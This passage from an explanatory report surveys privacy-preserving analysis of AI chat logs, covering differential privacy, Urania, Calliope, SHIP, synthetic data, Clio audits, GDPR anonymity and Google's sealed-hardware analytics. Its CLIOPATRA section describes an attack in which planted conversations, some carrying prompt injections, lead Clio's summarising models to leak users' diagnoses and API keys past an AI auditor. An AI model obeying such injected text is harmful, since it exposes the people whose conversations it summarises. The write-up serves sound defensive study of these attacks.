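Developers want new figures often so they can tell whether a change to the model made things worse. But each report on the same people reveals a little more about them. Suppose a hospital's true count stays at 15 for a year, and the hospital publishes a noisy figure every week, with ε at 1 and fresh noise each time. The average of the 52 figures has a standard deviation of only 0.2, so rounding it to the nearest whole number will almost certainly give 15.

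The composition rule accounts for this. If several reports each satisfy differential privacy, together they satisfy it with an ε and a δ equal to the sums of their separate values. The hospital's 52 reports together have an ε of 52, which gives no meaningful protection. The rule also covers reports from different organisations. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, two hospitals publish separate statistics with the same ε, and a patient who attends both is protected only at 2ε.

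Analysts therefore often fix a total in advance, called a privacy budget, and divide it among the reports. If the budget for a year is ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, each weekly report gets 1/52 of both, and the noise on a weekly count has a standard deviation of about 74. The threshold for unlisted failures is 14 users with one report a year, about 190 with monthly reports, and about 890 with weekly reports, so it rises slightly faster than the number of reports. A hospital that wants to detect new failures early would therefore have to wait until hundreds of people had encountered them.

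The simple sum overstates the privacy loss when there are many reports. Variants of differential privacy calculate the total more precisely and allow Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, with which the loss accumulates more slowly. By a standard conversion, the weekly noise needed for the same yearly budget drops from about 74 to about 39.

Harrison and Manurangsi, who work at Google, used one of these variants to find the best rule for publishing unlisted categories when each user contributes to only one. They also found that a different rule publishes more categories for the same privacy budget if the analyst doesn't need their counts. A developer looking for new kinds of failure might well accept names without counts, since the main goal is to learn what the failures are. When users contribute to several categories, Harrison and Manurangsi show that in some settings no single rule is best for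 every dataset.

A smaller unit of privacy makes frequent reports appear to use less of the privacy budget. If the unit is one conversation, and each conversation appears in only one weekly report, the budget per conversation stays at 1 all year. But a radiologist who uses the model every week still contributes to all 52 reports, so that person's protection weakens just as before. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's production system, which treats one upload from a device as the unit and limits how many results can include it.

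No accounting method removes the limit entirely. Dwork and colleagues recount a 2003 result by Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim, who showed that someone who can ask enough questions can reconstruct almost a whole database unless the noise in the answers is very large. In her 2011 tutorial, Dwork says research in this field aims to postpone the point at which this happens for as long as possible.

### Facts about whole groups

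Differential privacy limits what people can learn about someone from her participation, but not what they can learn about her from everyone else's data. Dwork gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study shows that smoking causes cancer. The study would have harmed her just as much if she had not taken part. No privacy definition could prevent this harm without also preventing the study from finding anything useful.

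This matters in a workplace, where groups are often small and everybody knows who belongs to them. Suppose 15 of a department's 16 radiologists sign the model's drafts without changing them, and the hospital publishes a count of 14.7, with enough noise added to satisfy differential privacy at ε = 1. The head of department could still reasonably suspect any of the 16 of careless checking, even if that radiologist had opted out. To prevent staff monitoring, a works council would need to restrict which groups the hospital reports on as well as require noise.

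The same applies to a company whose staff are individually protected. If a bank reports that about 1,900 of its 5,000 employees asked the model about redundancy terms, the noise hides each employee's question but not that the bank's staff are worried about their jobs. Only a guarantee for the whole organisation would hide that, and it would need as much noise as in the example of the 40 customers. Even then, if 12 of 40 hospitals report that a model omits tumours, patients may question a hospital that never took part.

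## Experiments on how much detail survives formal privacy

Noise affects a count predictably, but developers also want written descriptions of how people use a model, which are harder to protect. Google's Urania was the first system to describe groups of conversations with a differential privacy guarantee covering every step. Liu and colleagues built it in 2025 and measured how much detail its descriptions lost.

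### How Urania writes descriptions from keywords

Urania starts much as Clio does. A language model condenses each conversation to a sentence of at most 20 words, and a second model converts the sentence into an embedding. The clustering step has to differ, because in ordinary k-means one unusual record can pull a cluster's centre towards itself, as *CLIOPATRA* (2026) explains. Urania uses a noisy version in which no single conversation has much effect on the centres' positions. It then assigns each conversation to the nearest centre and keeps these assignments secret.

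Next, Urania adds noise to the number of conversations in each cluster and drops any cluster whose noisy size is below a minimum. The noise occasionally pushes an empty cluster above the minimum. Urania then gives that cluster random keywords, since a blank entry would reveal that the true count was zero.

Urania samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a language model picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts how often the model picked each keyword, adds noise to the counts, and keeps the keywords with the highest noisy counts. A model then writes a topic name and a two-sentence description from those keywords alone.

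Clio's privacy depends on models following instructions to leave out personal details, but Urania's guarantee holds even if they don't. Suppose the radiologist's chat about the goalkeeper contains text that makes the model ignore its instructions. At worst, the model picks five misleading keywords from the list, which changes five counts by one each, and the noise is large enough to hide the change. The model that writes the description can't reveal the goalkeeper's name because it never receives the conversation. It could still write a false description, but that wouldn't weaken the privacy guarantee.

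The keyword list must not leak private information either. Liu and colleagues tried extracting one from the private conversations with differential privacy, which uses some of the privacy budget. They also built one from WildChat, which uses none of the budget because those chats are already public.

### What the noise removed

Liu and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to test Urania on LMSYS-1M-Chat, a public collection of chats with language models. Because Anthropic has not released Clio's code, the researchers wrote a simplified version without privacy protection as a baseline. They then used standard software to extract topics from both systems' summaries and measure how many of the baseline's topics Urania had captured.

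| ε for clustering | ε for keyword counts | Total ε | Topic overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No noise | No limit | 0.907 |
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 0.723 |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 0.461 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 0.271 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.078 |

The totals include an ε of 1 for the cluster sizes and another 1 for extracting the keyword list. The paper's theorem leaves out the ε for the list, so its totals are 16, 13, 7 and 4.

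Writing from keywords alone loses little detail, since the overlap was still 0.907 without noise. Most of the loss comes from the noise. Between the first two private settings, the number of clusters fell by 11%, from about 3,700 to 3,300, but topic overlap fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the noisy clustering drops certain types of conversation entirely, though they could not tell which. At the strictest setting, only about 300 clusters remained. The program had placed many cluster centres far from the data, and some attracted no conversations.

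Even the strictest setting, which the paper labels "High Privacy", has an ε of 5 and guarantees little protection. With an ε of 17, one conversation could make a given result 24 million times as likely. Real leakage may be much smaller than these limits. But the commonly recommended ε of 1 would preserve even less detail than the 8% of topics in the last row.

A better keyword list recovers some of the loss. At the second private setting, a list chosen by a language model raised the overlap from 0.461 to 0.589 without using more of the privacy budget. But a list of 200 words can't cover everything. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the yardstick put the chat under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues suggest that "Russian" may not have been on the list. A detail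 as specific as "omits second lesion" would be far less likely to appear on such a list.

### Why AI judges preferred the vaguer summaries

Liu and colleagues also showed a language model sample conversations, each with Urania's summary and the yardstick's, and asked which summary was better. It chose Urania's in 62% to 70% of comparisons, including 64% at the strictest setting. However, both kinds of summary scored low when a model rated them separately, averaging below 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

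The two results are compatible because the first test only compared two poor summaries with each other. A short label for a whole cluster is bound to be a bad summary of any one conversation in it. Liu and colleagues think the judge may have mistaken broad wording for thorough coverage, and that people would be more likely to notice the missing specifics. The test also doesn't penalize a system for losing topics. A system that put every chat about programming, cooking and medicine under "Requests for practical help" might score well and still be useless to a developer.

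The same problem affects another measure in the paper, the similarity in meaning between each private summary and the nearest one from the yardstick. It stayed at about 0.75 as privacy tightened and was highest, at 0.77, in the strictest setting. The 300 surviving descriptions each resembled something in the yardstick, but the measure does not count the topics that none of them covered. Topic overlap is more informative for a developer looking for failures.

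### What larger samples and newer methods recover

Google's study of image editing, which applied Urania to 2.1 million Gemini conversations, shows that much more detail can survive with enough data. One of its roughly 800 clusters is "Crying with Celebrities at Night in Convenience Stores". Yet Tucker-Ray and colleagues report a total ε of at most 0.04 per conversation, a far stricter privacy limit than any setting in the original experiment.

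Random sampling helps make this possible. If each conversation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of entering an analysis, and nobody knows which ones did, an analysis run at ε = 3.7 gives every conversation an effective ε just under 0.04. Google has enough conversations to discard nearly all of them, but a hospital with 200,000 a year would be left with about 200, barely enough for one cluster.

The protection also prevented Tucker-Ray and colleagues from checking the labels against the conversations, so they treat their results as rough rankings. A hospital could check its labels by having its own authorised staff read a sample of conversations and tell the developer how often the labels were wrong.

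*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) replaces the noisy clustering that badly degraded Urania's results. A language model writes a summary and five free-form keywords for each document. The program publishes only the keywords that pass a differentially private threshold, and a model uses them to propose topics. A model then sorts the summaries into those topics, and the process repeats within each topic to find narrower ones.

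When the privacy budget is small, fewer keywords survive and the topics become broader. If none survive, the model proposes topics from general knowledge. The noisy document counts still come from the data, but the topics are guesses. This version therefore degrades smoothly as the budget shrinks, but it may not discover anything.

Cohen and colleagues compared Calliope with Urania on six public datasets, including banking queries and film reviews, with ε at 0.1, 1 and 10. Language models matched documents to the right description more often with Calliope, which also did better in side-by-side comparisons, some of them judged by people. Calliope's lead is more convincing because Urania had twice the stated privacy budget in these tests. Calliope costs more to run, at about $175 against $40 for the largest dataset, which has over a million short utterances.

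Rare problems still go undetected. With ε at 1 and a single level of topics, a keyword must appear in roughly 150 documents to pass the threshold, because half the privacy budget goes to keywords and each document can contribute up to five. Adding levels divides the budget further and raises the number of documents required.

*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts from the questions an analyst wants answered, such as which tests doctors suggest for which symptoms in medical chats. A language model turns the questions into the columns of a table, such as "symptom" and "suggested test". For each column, the system combines categories found privately in the data with others that a model proposes. It then publishes a table of invented rows in which the categories occur together about as often as in the real conversations.

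To test this, Chen and colleagues had an AI agent answer questions about WildChat using only what each system had published. At ε = 1, the agent got 63% right with SHIP and 6% with Urania. The comparison favours SHIP, which the researchers designed for such questions, while Urania is meant for open-ended exploration. The reference answers also drew on three-level categories, like SHIP's, which may have helped it further. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that developers who know what they want to ask should not rely on cluster descriptions like Urania's.

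SHIP scored 59% on this test with ε at 10. The extra privacy budget did not improve its score, so noise was probably not the limiting factor. A simpler system, which used categories a model had chosen without seeing the data, scored 35% with ε at 1 and only 39% with ε at 10, since a weaker privacy guarantee can't make up for missing categories.

### Extending the guarantee to whole users

Urania, Calliope and SHIP all protect one conversation or document at a time. Razeghi (2026), in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, explains why it is difficult to extend Urania to protect all of a user's conversations together. One person's conversations can shift the cluster centres and change the counts in many clusters, so the analysis would have to limit each person's influence at every stage.

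Razeghi's system, DP-SPIN, avoids clusters. The analyst fixes a list of concepts in advance, from public or separate data, and each record adds a total weight of at most 1 to the concepts it expresses. The program adds up each user's weights into a list z and shrinks it if the total exceeds a limit B:

shrunken list = z · B / max(B, total of z).

The noise then depends on B, not on how many records the user has. A language model writes a report from the noisy totals, and a separate program rejects any draft that mentions unpublished concepts or misstates the figures or rankings. Razeghi tested the user-level version on Amazon and Yelp reviews.

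This shrinking can hide a rare failure. Suppose 30 radiologists each have 100 conversations, and each sees the model omit a lesion once. If every conversation starts with a weight of 1 and B is also 1, the weight of each failure shrinks to 0.01. The 30 failures add up to 0.3, which is too small to detect amid noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 when ε is 1.

Raising B to 100 would restore the total to 30, but it would also raise the standard deviation of the noise to about 140. A hospital that wants to report on failures would do better to count them separately from general usage, listing only failures as concepts so that ordinary conversations have no weight. Each radiologist then contributes a full 1, and the total is 30 with a standard deviation of 1.4.

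### Synthetic conversations in place of labels

Synthetic text might give engineers examples to run, which even an accurate label doesn't. A model trained with differential privacy on private records can generate new records that resemble them. *ACTG-ARL* (Hu, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, developed largely at Google, that does this in two main stages.

First, a language model describes each private text by filling in a form with fixed options. The form for clinical notes has eight fields, including medical specialty, age group and outcome. Then a program called AIM measures how often the options occur together, adds noise, and generates synthetic forms with similar patterns.

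In the second stage, the researchers train a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to write a text that matches a given form. The training limits how much any one private text can change the model at each step and adds noise to the change. Once trained, the model can write any number of new texts from the invented forms with no further loss of privacy.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on about 29,000 scientific abstracts and 240,000 clinical notes, with ε set to 1 and 4. Its output resembled the private texts about 20% more closely than that of earlier methods, as measured by MAUVE, a standard similarity score. It also matched the frequencies of the form's options about 50% better.

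Individual texts were less reliable. On the abstracts, the model's output matched 66% of the options on the form without privacy, but only 53% with it. Hu and colleagues then rewarded the model for matching more options, but the model began writing single sentences that matched every option and no longer looked like abstracts. Training it at the same time on its own best full-length outputs stopped this and brought accuracy back close to 66%. An engineer who asked for a particular kind of case would still find about a third of the details wrong.

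A customer could plausibly run the whole method on its own hardware. It still outperformed competing methods when an open-weights model filled in the forms instead of Google's model. A single A100 graphics card produced 5,000 texts in about 20 minutes. But Hu and colleagues have not tested the method on conversations.

### Would a rare failure survive?

The form has no option for a failure that nobody anticipated, so the model filling it in would have to choose "Other" or ignore the failure. The training could still pick up the failure from the text itself, but differential privacy limits this.

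Suppose ε is 1 and three of the 240,000 notes contain a new kind of omission. Those three notes can raise the chance that the omission appears anywhere in the synthetic set to at most e³, or about 20, times what it would have been without them, plus a few in a million. The synthetic set will almost certainly not contain the omission if the model would almost never generate it by itself, but if the model often generates such omissions, they will appear whether or not the hospital ever had a real case. Either way, developers can learn little from the synthetic set about whether the failure happened. A failure in thousands of notes could show up clearly, because the limit grows with every affected record.

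Other researchers exclude rare texts on purpose. Differential privacy allows a system to produce, by chance, something close to one person's unusual text. Bao, Chang and colleagues (2026) consider this undesirable in *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings*. Their system finds regions of the embedding map that contain many users' texts, publishes a noisy average for each, and turns the averages back into text. They also formally require that, with high probability, the output not be close to any text with too few neighbours. The system needs no central holder of the raw texts, and on four benchmarks it performed about as well as the best method that does need one. It would suit a developer who wants to see typical requests, but it would filter out evidence of a new failure along with the unusual patient's text.

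Synthetic requests could still help developers find failures. An omitted lesion may be rare, but requests to draft a conclusion from a list of findings are common, so realistic synthetic versions should survive. A developer could run 5,000 of these through the next model and check whether each conclusion mentions every important finding. This method might also catch the misread prostate-cancer marker, since small harmless rises are common in patients' histories. But the synthetic histories would have to reproduce those rises accurately, and someone would have to notice that "progression" was the wrong word.

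## Attacks and audits that tested whether summaries leak

In 2024, Anthropic tested Clio's privacy by checking summaries of ordinary conversations for private details. The test did not cover attackers who add conversations of their own. In 2026, three researchers from University College London, the University of California, Riverside, and Google tried this attack on a copy of Clio.

### Planting conversations in a copy of Clio

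*CLIOPATRA*, a paper for the NeurIPS 2026 machine-learning conference, simulates an attacker who wants to learn one person's disease. The attacker knows the person's age, gender and one symptom, perhaps from a mutual friend. The attacker plants conversations similar to the victim's, then reads the published summaries. Planting conversations weakens two of Clio's protections. The planted conversations count towards the minimum group size, so the victim's conversation may share a cluster with hardly any other genuine ones. They also contain instructions that Clio's models may follow by mistake, an attack known as prompt injection.

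The researchers ran Clio's published prompts on their own machine and did not attack Anthropic's live service. They created 100 synthetic medical chats, each mentioning an age, a gender, symptoms and one of 47 diseases. In each run, they mixed one of these chats with 1,000 WildChat conversations. If the summaries revealed nothing, the attacker guessed. As a baseline, a language model given only the facts the attacker already knew guessed 22% of the diseases correctly.

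The researchers tried four families of models inside Clio. The last two columns of the table describe a cautious attacker who answers only when a summary clearly reveals a disease.

| Models running Clio | Correct, using a text search | Correct, using a language model to read the summaries | Cautious attacker: targets answered | Cautious attacker: answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 71% | 81% | 65% | 98% |
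| Gemma 3 | 37% | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 37% | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 34% | 39% | 17% | 100% |

The paper's abstract gives a success rate of "up to 65%" with nearly perfect precision. This appears to be the cautious attacker's result against Qwen, where the attacker abstained on 35% of targets and got all but one of the others right. With Claude, the same attacker abstained on 83%.

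That leaves 17 of the 100 targets, which measures what Clio leaked with Claude better than the 34% or 39% does. About half of the correct answers in the 34% were guesses that needed no summary. Guessing would also have given the right disease for four of the 17, so the summaries revealed about 13 diseases that the attacker would otherwise have missed. The attacker also knew which answers to trust, which makes the leak more harmful than a slightly better guess about everyone.

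Claude leaked least, unsurprisingly, since Anthropic wrote Clio's prompts for it. But customers who analyse conversations on their own hardware are likely to use open-weights models, as Phylliida did when running OpenClio with a Qwen 3 model. The Qwen results may therefore be closer to what a hospital could expect.

The attack becomes less effective as the sample grows, because the planted conversations are less likely to end up in the victim's cluster. With Claude and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the cautious version gave an answer for 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The last figure represents two targets, so the true rate could be from about 0.2% to 7%. All the synthetic chats named the disease, which many real patients would not do.

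### Why the AI auditor blocked nothing

The researchers left Clio's final AI auditor out of the main runs and tested it separately on 163 descriptions from which the cautious attacker had extracted a disease. It blocked none of them, even when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the rating. More than half received a 5, the best privacy rating.

The auditor justified these ratings by noting that the descriptions contained no names or places, that age and gender are common information, and that the illnesses were generic. That is a reasonable reading of Clio's scale, which measures whether a description identifies someone. But a description that fits thousands of people can still inform an attacker who already has one of them in mind. A colleague who knows that a particular 47-year-old man asked Claude about his breathing may learn his diagnosis from "a 47-year-old man with breathing trouble and a history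 of lung cancer".

The auditor sees only the description, so even a better model couldn't tell whether a detail came from 50 people or from one person surrounded by planted conversations. The result weakens Anthropic's 2024 finding that its cluster descriptions contained no private details, since that finding relied on the same kind of auditor.

Formal privacy limits this attack much more effectively. With Claude models and a simplified version of Urania, only 48% of the cautious attacker's answers were correct, even at ε = 25, a very weak privacy setting. One of the three researchers, Peter Kairouz of Google, also helped design Urania, but the result is what the theory predicts.

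### Summaries that quote conversations

Tools that quote conversations can leak private details even when no one attacks them. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) generated 3,000 synthetic conversations on 24 topics and gave each a 60% chance of containing planted strings, such as fake email addresses and phone numbers. A program grouped the conversations into 54 clusters and described each cluster by copying examples from it.

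The descriptions of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained planted strings (96%) leaked at least one. But each description quoted just a few conversations, so only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings (3%) leaked.

Mehta then withheld clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and deleted text that matched the patterns of common identifiers. No planted strings leaked, but the number of published clusters fell by 41%. The deletion probably prevented most of the leaks, since the withheld clusters had contained only 7% of the planted strings. The test was also easy for the deletion program, which was told to look for strings like the planted ones. It would have missed identifying descriptions such as "a professional goalkeeper with a rare bone tumour".

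Clio's models write their own descriptions, so these leak rates don't apply to it. They matter more to customers who build their own tools. Those customers would be tempted to include quoted examples, because developers need reproducible ones to fix faults.

### Anthropic's threat model and the Imperial College audit

In August 2026, Anthropic released cluster descriptions from a pilot with outside researchers, along with a privacy threat model, a description of the attackers and harms that the system should withstand. The attacker in this model is based on the "motivated intruder", which guidance from the UK's data protection regulator describes as a competent person who will use any public resource to identify someone. Anthropic also assumes that the attacker has the most capable AI models and knows how the analysis works.

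The threat model covers four harms:

- linking a particular person to their use of Claude
- learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person
- attributing a fact to the members of a small group
- linking an organisation to something it has not made public

An attack can succeed without singling anyone out. Narrowing a cluster to 20 real people matters much more if the cluster is about ending a relationship than if it is about swimming. Working out a withheld count by subtraction counts as a harm only if it leads to one of the four.

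Anthropic gave this document and the cluster descriptions to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London. The team had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with more available if needed. According to Anthropic, the team could not reidentify any user or find any violation of the threat model.

The team did link one cluster to a popular open-source project with high confidence, because its description matched distinctive features of the software. Anthropic did not consider this a violation, because the link revealed nothing about who was using the project. It still plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially, make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases, and test future releases with the team's linking method.

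This is stronger evidence than the 2024 test. But the Imperial team received finished descriptions that Anthropic staff had already reviewed, and it could not plant conversations. The audit's results are therefore compatible with the attack's, since reading the output may reveal little to someone who has not also influenced the input. Urania's designers had earlier tried to detect from a Clio-like system's output whether it had processed a particular conversation, and *CLIOPATRA* describes that attempt as mostly ineffective.

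### Could someone plant enough conversations?

Anthropic considered the possibility of attackers planting conversations and called the difficulty "far out of proportion to the reward". It reveals a study's dates only afterwards, so attackers would not know when to act or what the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be randomly sampled from a huge volume of traffic, form a large enough cluster, and get past automated and human review.

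Random sampling is the strongest of these obstacles. Suppose a study uses one conversation in a thousand. An attacker would have to plant about 50,000 conversations to get 50 into the sample, and the victim's conversation would still have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being included, no matter how many the attacker planted. The researchers avoided this problem in their experiment by always including the victim's conversation.

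The researchers reply that giving outsiders access to Clio creates new potential attackers, because an outside researcher, or someone who knows one, may learn a study's design in advance and plant conversations to suit it. Anthropic says it doesn't treat a study's configuration as secret, but its argument depends partly on attackers not knowing the dates and questions until the study is over.

The researchers also point out that criminals already send conversations to Claude in bulk, citing Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). WDEZ describes one case in which Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba. They came from over 3,500 allegedly fraudulent accounts, at up to nearly 3 million a day. The alleged aim was to train a rival model on Claude's answers, which is far more valuable than learning a stranger's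 diagnosis. The case shows that it is possible to plant conversations on this scale, but not that anyone would do so to read a cluster description.

Human review may help less than Anthropic expects. The researchers also tested an attack disguised to produce harmless-looking summaries. With Claude, the cautious attacker answered for 25% of targets, compared with 26% without the disguise.

When the researchers reported the attack, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access to Clio. Its argument about planted conversations is convincing when a stranger attacks a huge consumer service. It is less convincing when the attacker is close to a study, and it mostly does not hold when a hospital analyses its own conversations.

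### When the customer runs the tool and the developer reads the results

A hospital with 200,000 conversations a year would probably analyse all of them, so a victim's conversation would always be included. A weekly report would cover about 4,000 conversations. That is between the two sample sizes at which the cautious attacker answered for 26% and 8% of targets with Claude. The risk could be much higher with an open model. Even among 100,000 chats, the planted conversations joined the victim's cluster for 36% of targets with Qwen, compared with 5% with Claude.

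Repeated reports add another risk. A hospital's weekly reports would describe largely the same staff, so readers could compare them and look for what changed when someone joined or left. By contrast, Anthropic considers combining its own studies ineffective because each draws a new random sample from a different period.

Hospital staff could attack by planting conversations, and they may know a colleague's symptoms, but they would also need to see the report. The developer would see the report and normally couldn't plant conversations, but it might write the questions and supply the software. That would give it more influence than the outside researchers had in Anthropic's pilot. Anthropic reviewed those researchers' questions and tried them on WildChat first, and a hospital would need to review and test the developer's questions in the same way.

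The organisation itself is also more exposed. Tamkin and colleagues defined private information to include anything that could identify a specific organisation, such as a 15-person business. Consumer clusters usually hide an organisation's identity by mixing many unrelated people, but a developer already knows which customer sent a report.

Suppose 60 employees of a bank use a model to prepare a secret purchase of an insurer. A cluster titled "Draft integration plans for acquiring an insurance company" would name nobody and meet a minimum of 50 users. It would probably get the auditor's top rating, yet it would reveal the deal to the developer. Raising the minimum group size might not help, because the bank's most important secrets may be the ones that the most employees work on.

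The Imperial team's finding would also matter more here. Anthropic thinks a cluster is very unlikely to expose a company's private software, because many unrelated users would have to be using that software and the pilot excluded business customers. But inside one company, hundreds of employees may use the same internal tool, and a cluster's description could reveal what the tool does.

Another experiment in *CLIOPATRA* suggests that technical secrets could leak too. The researchers created 100 requests to build an app, each containing a company's name and an API key, a code that works like a password for software. An attacker who knew the company and the type of app recovered 56% of the keys when Claude models ran Clio. The keys were random 24-character strings, so the attacker could not have guessed them. The requests told the assistant to reproduce the key exactly, which may have made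 it more likely to appear in the summaries.

A customer would therefore need someone who knows its confidential projects to read every description before it is sent out. Sending only counts for an agreed list of topics would be safer, but it would miss failures that aren't on the list.

### When a report is anonymous in law

European customers also have to consider the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which doesn't apply to anonymous information. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues EU-wide guidance on the law, proposed a new test of anonymity in July 2026. The draft was open for comments until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

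The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) treat information as personal data if it relates to someone the holder could identify by means "reasonably likely to be used". The same report can therefore be personal data for a hospital and anonymous for a developer. If the developer uses the report for its own purposes, the test depends on what the developer could find out, but if it processes the data on the hospital's behalf, the test depends on what the hospital could find out.

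Information passes the test if it contains no combination of details unique to one person, can't be matched to records about the same person elsewhere, and supports no specific and meaningful inference about an individual. Information that fails one of these criteria needs further analysis but may still be anonymous.

Totals can easily fail the inference criterion. In one of the EDPB's examples, a manager learns that everyone on a team answered a survey and that nobody rated the company's culture above 3 out of 5, so the manager knows that every member is critical of it. One way to check for such an inference is to remove the person's data from the original dataset and see whether the inference still works. Differential privacy uses the same comparison, so adding noise should help a hospital argue that its report is anonymous.

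A technique that identifies just one person can be enough to fail the test, so a 2% success rate is not reassuring. But the attacker must have good reason to trust the result. In the EDPB's example, someone who infers all the salaries in a large organisation but gets only one right, and can't tell which, has not made a successful inference. By contrast, the cautious attacker in the Clio experiment could tell which answers were right.

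The draft is compatible with Anthropic's argument about effort, because under it a risk can be insignificant if identifying someone would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. But the EDPB warns against relying on a lack of motivation to identify people, and expects AI agents to make identification cheaper. It also says that a contractual ban on identification is not equivalent to a legal one and should only supplement technical protection. A developer's promise not to identify patients would therefore not make a leaky report anonymous.

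Even if the finished report is anonymous, the hospital has to process personal data to produce it, so it needs a legal basis and a specific exemption for health data. The EDPB presumes that an organisation can rely on its original basis if the anonymisation is part of the same activity and serves the same purpose. Treating patients and improving a developer's next model are arguably different purposes.

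The GDPR protects only individuals' personal data, so a report could pass this test and still reveal the bank's planned acquisition. The bank would have to rely on a confidentiality agreement and its own review of what it sends to protect that secret.

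## Analysis across phones and other devices whose data the operator cannot read

Technology companies already analyse data that they have promised not to read, mostly on phones. Google introduced this approach in 2020 as federated analytics. The data starts out on many separate devices, and the analyst receives only a combined result. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google uses it for Gboard, an Android keyboard that people use in more than 900 languages. Gboard has to learn new words that many people type, without revealing private ones such as a rare surname.

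Google's earlier method used local noise, meaning each phone randomised its answers before sending them. If Google had looked at the individual answers, the guarantee would have been only ε = 10 per phone per day, which lets one phone's data make a result up to 22,000 times as likely. The method took weeks to run and often found no new words in languages with few users. Its replacement, which adds noise to the totals, found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days with an ε of about 1.1 per phone per week.

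Adding noise centrally normally requires trusting whoever holds the exact data. Google's replacement keeps that data in trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor, so that Google's own staff can't read it.

### What sealed hardware can prove

The processor encrypts the memory that a sealed program uses. Administrators who control the rest of the machine can shut the program down, but they can't read its data or change what it does.

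The chip can also prove to a distant device which program it is running, a process called remote attestation. *Federated Analytics in Practice* (Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works in Papaya, Meta's system for analysing data on phones. Meta makes the program available for inspection along with its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. The chip then produces a statement, practically impossible to forge, that contains the hash of the program it is running, the program's settings, and what the phone needs to set up an encrypted connection. The phone sends its data only if this hash matches the published one, and it encrypts the data so that only that program can read it.

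Attestation proves only that a particular program is running. Someone still has to read the code to find out whether it protects privacy.

### One voice note's path through Google's system

In a June 2026 talk, *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, Tandon gives the example of a voice note transcribed by Recorder, an app on Google's Pixel phones. In the note, a user reminds themselves to call an insurance office about Michael Turner's claim and dictates a policy number, a phone number and a home address. Google would like to know what people use Recorder for, but it shouldn't see Turner's address.

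In October 2025, Cheu and colleagues described a system for analyzing data on phones that the operator cannot read. If the phone's owner has turned on a setting called "Improve for everyone", the phone may select a transcript for analysis. The phone first gets an encryption key from a key management service. This service runs in sealed hardware, on several machines so that one crash won't destroy the keys.

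The phone encrypts the transcript and attaches an access policy. The policy names the programs that may process the transcript, the ε and δ they must use, and how many results the transcript may contribute to. The phone sends both in a single upload and can then disconnect.

At this point nobody at Google can open the upload. When a processing program on another sealed machine requests the key, the key service uses attestation to check that the policy allows the program. The phone therefore has to verify only the key service, which verifies everything else.

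Inside the sealed machine, Gemma 3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter open-weights model from Google, reads the transcript and assigns it to a category such as "Reminder". The program resets the model after each upload so that nothing from one note can affect the next. Several machines count the categories in parallel, and a final one combines the counts, adds noise and drops rare categories. In Tandon's example, the analyst sees totals for reminders and business meetings but not for "Alien encounter".

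The key service must also record which uploads contributed to a result before the final total can be unlocked. Otherwise Google could repeat the analysis with fresh noise each time and average the noise away.

The program must also cap how much one upload can add to the totals. Nobody can look at the data to choose a sensible cap, so the program estimates one from a random sample of the uploads and calculates the results from the rest. It must add noise to this estimate, because otherwise an attacker could mix a victim's upload with 99 fake ones, chosen so that the cap depended entirely on the victim's data.

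### How outsiders can check the system

Google publishes the source code of the key service and the processing programs. Anyone can compile it and should get files with the same hashes as those Google runs. Google also records the software and the access policies in Rekor, a public log designed to reveal tampering. A phone will not upload anything unless the log contains the key service's software and the policy, so Google can't show auditors one policy while giving some phones another.

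These checks cover the privacy limits but not the questions Google asks. The policy does not fix the model's prompt, which an analyst can change at any time. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025) argue in *Toward provably private insights into AI use* that this is safe because the noise protects individuals whatever the prompt is. If an analyst asked "Does this note mention Michael Turner's insurance claim?", the answer would be a noisy count that barely depended on any one note.

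The argument applies to individuals but not to groups, so a works council would still want to know whether an employer was asking "Is this employee looking for another job?"

### What Google has measured with it

The main result Google has published from Recorder is a chart of the topics in people's transcripts, with ε = 1. The chart shows the app's developers how common each use is.

Lagzdin and Ramage describe the privacy guarantee as "user-level", whereas Cheu and colleagues treat each upload as the unit of privacy. The two descriptions are equivalent only if each phone uploads once during the period the guarantee covers. A user who uploads more often has weaker protection. Google plans to regroup uploads by user before adding noise, which would remove the problem.

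The same system could look for failures. Lagzdin and Ramage suggest asking the sealed model whether a user is frustrated, or having it rate the accuracy of Recorder's summaries. But in June 2026 Tandon still listed such ratings as future work. Google's production analyses used only Gemma 3 4B on ordinary processors, in batches of up to roughly 100,000 inputs. Models with more than 20 billion parameters will need graphics chips or similar hardware with the same protections.

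Google has shown that it can count topics without reading transcripts, but has not yet reported using this method to find and fix a fault. A 4-billion-parameter model might well fail to notice that a radiology report omits a lesion, and developers couldn't open the report to check.

### Gaps that Google acknowledges

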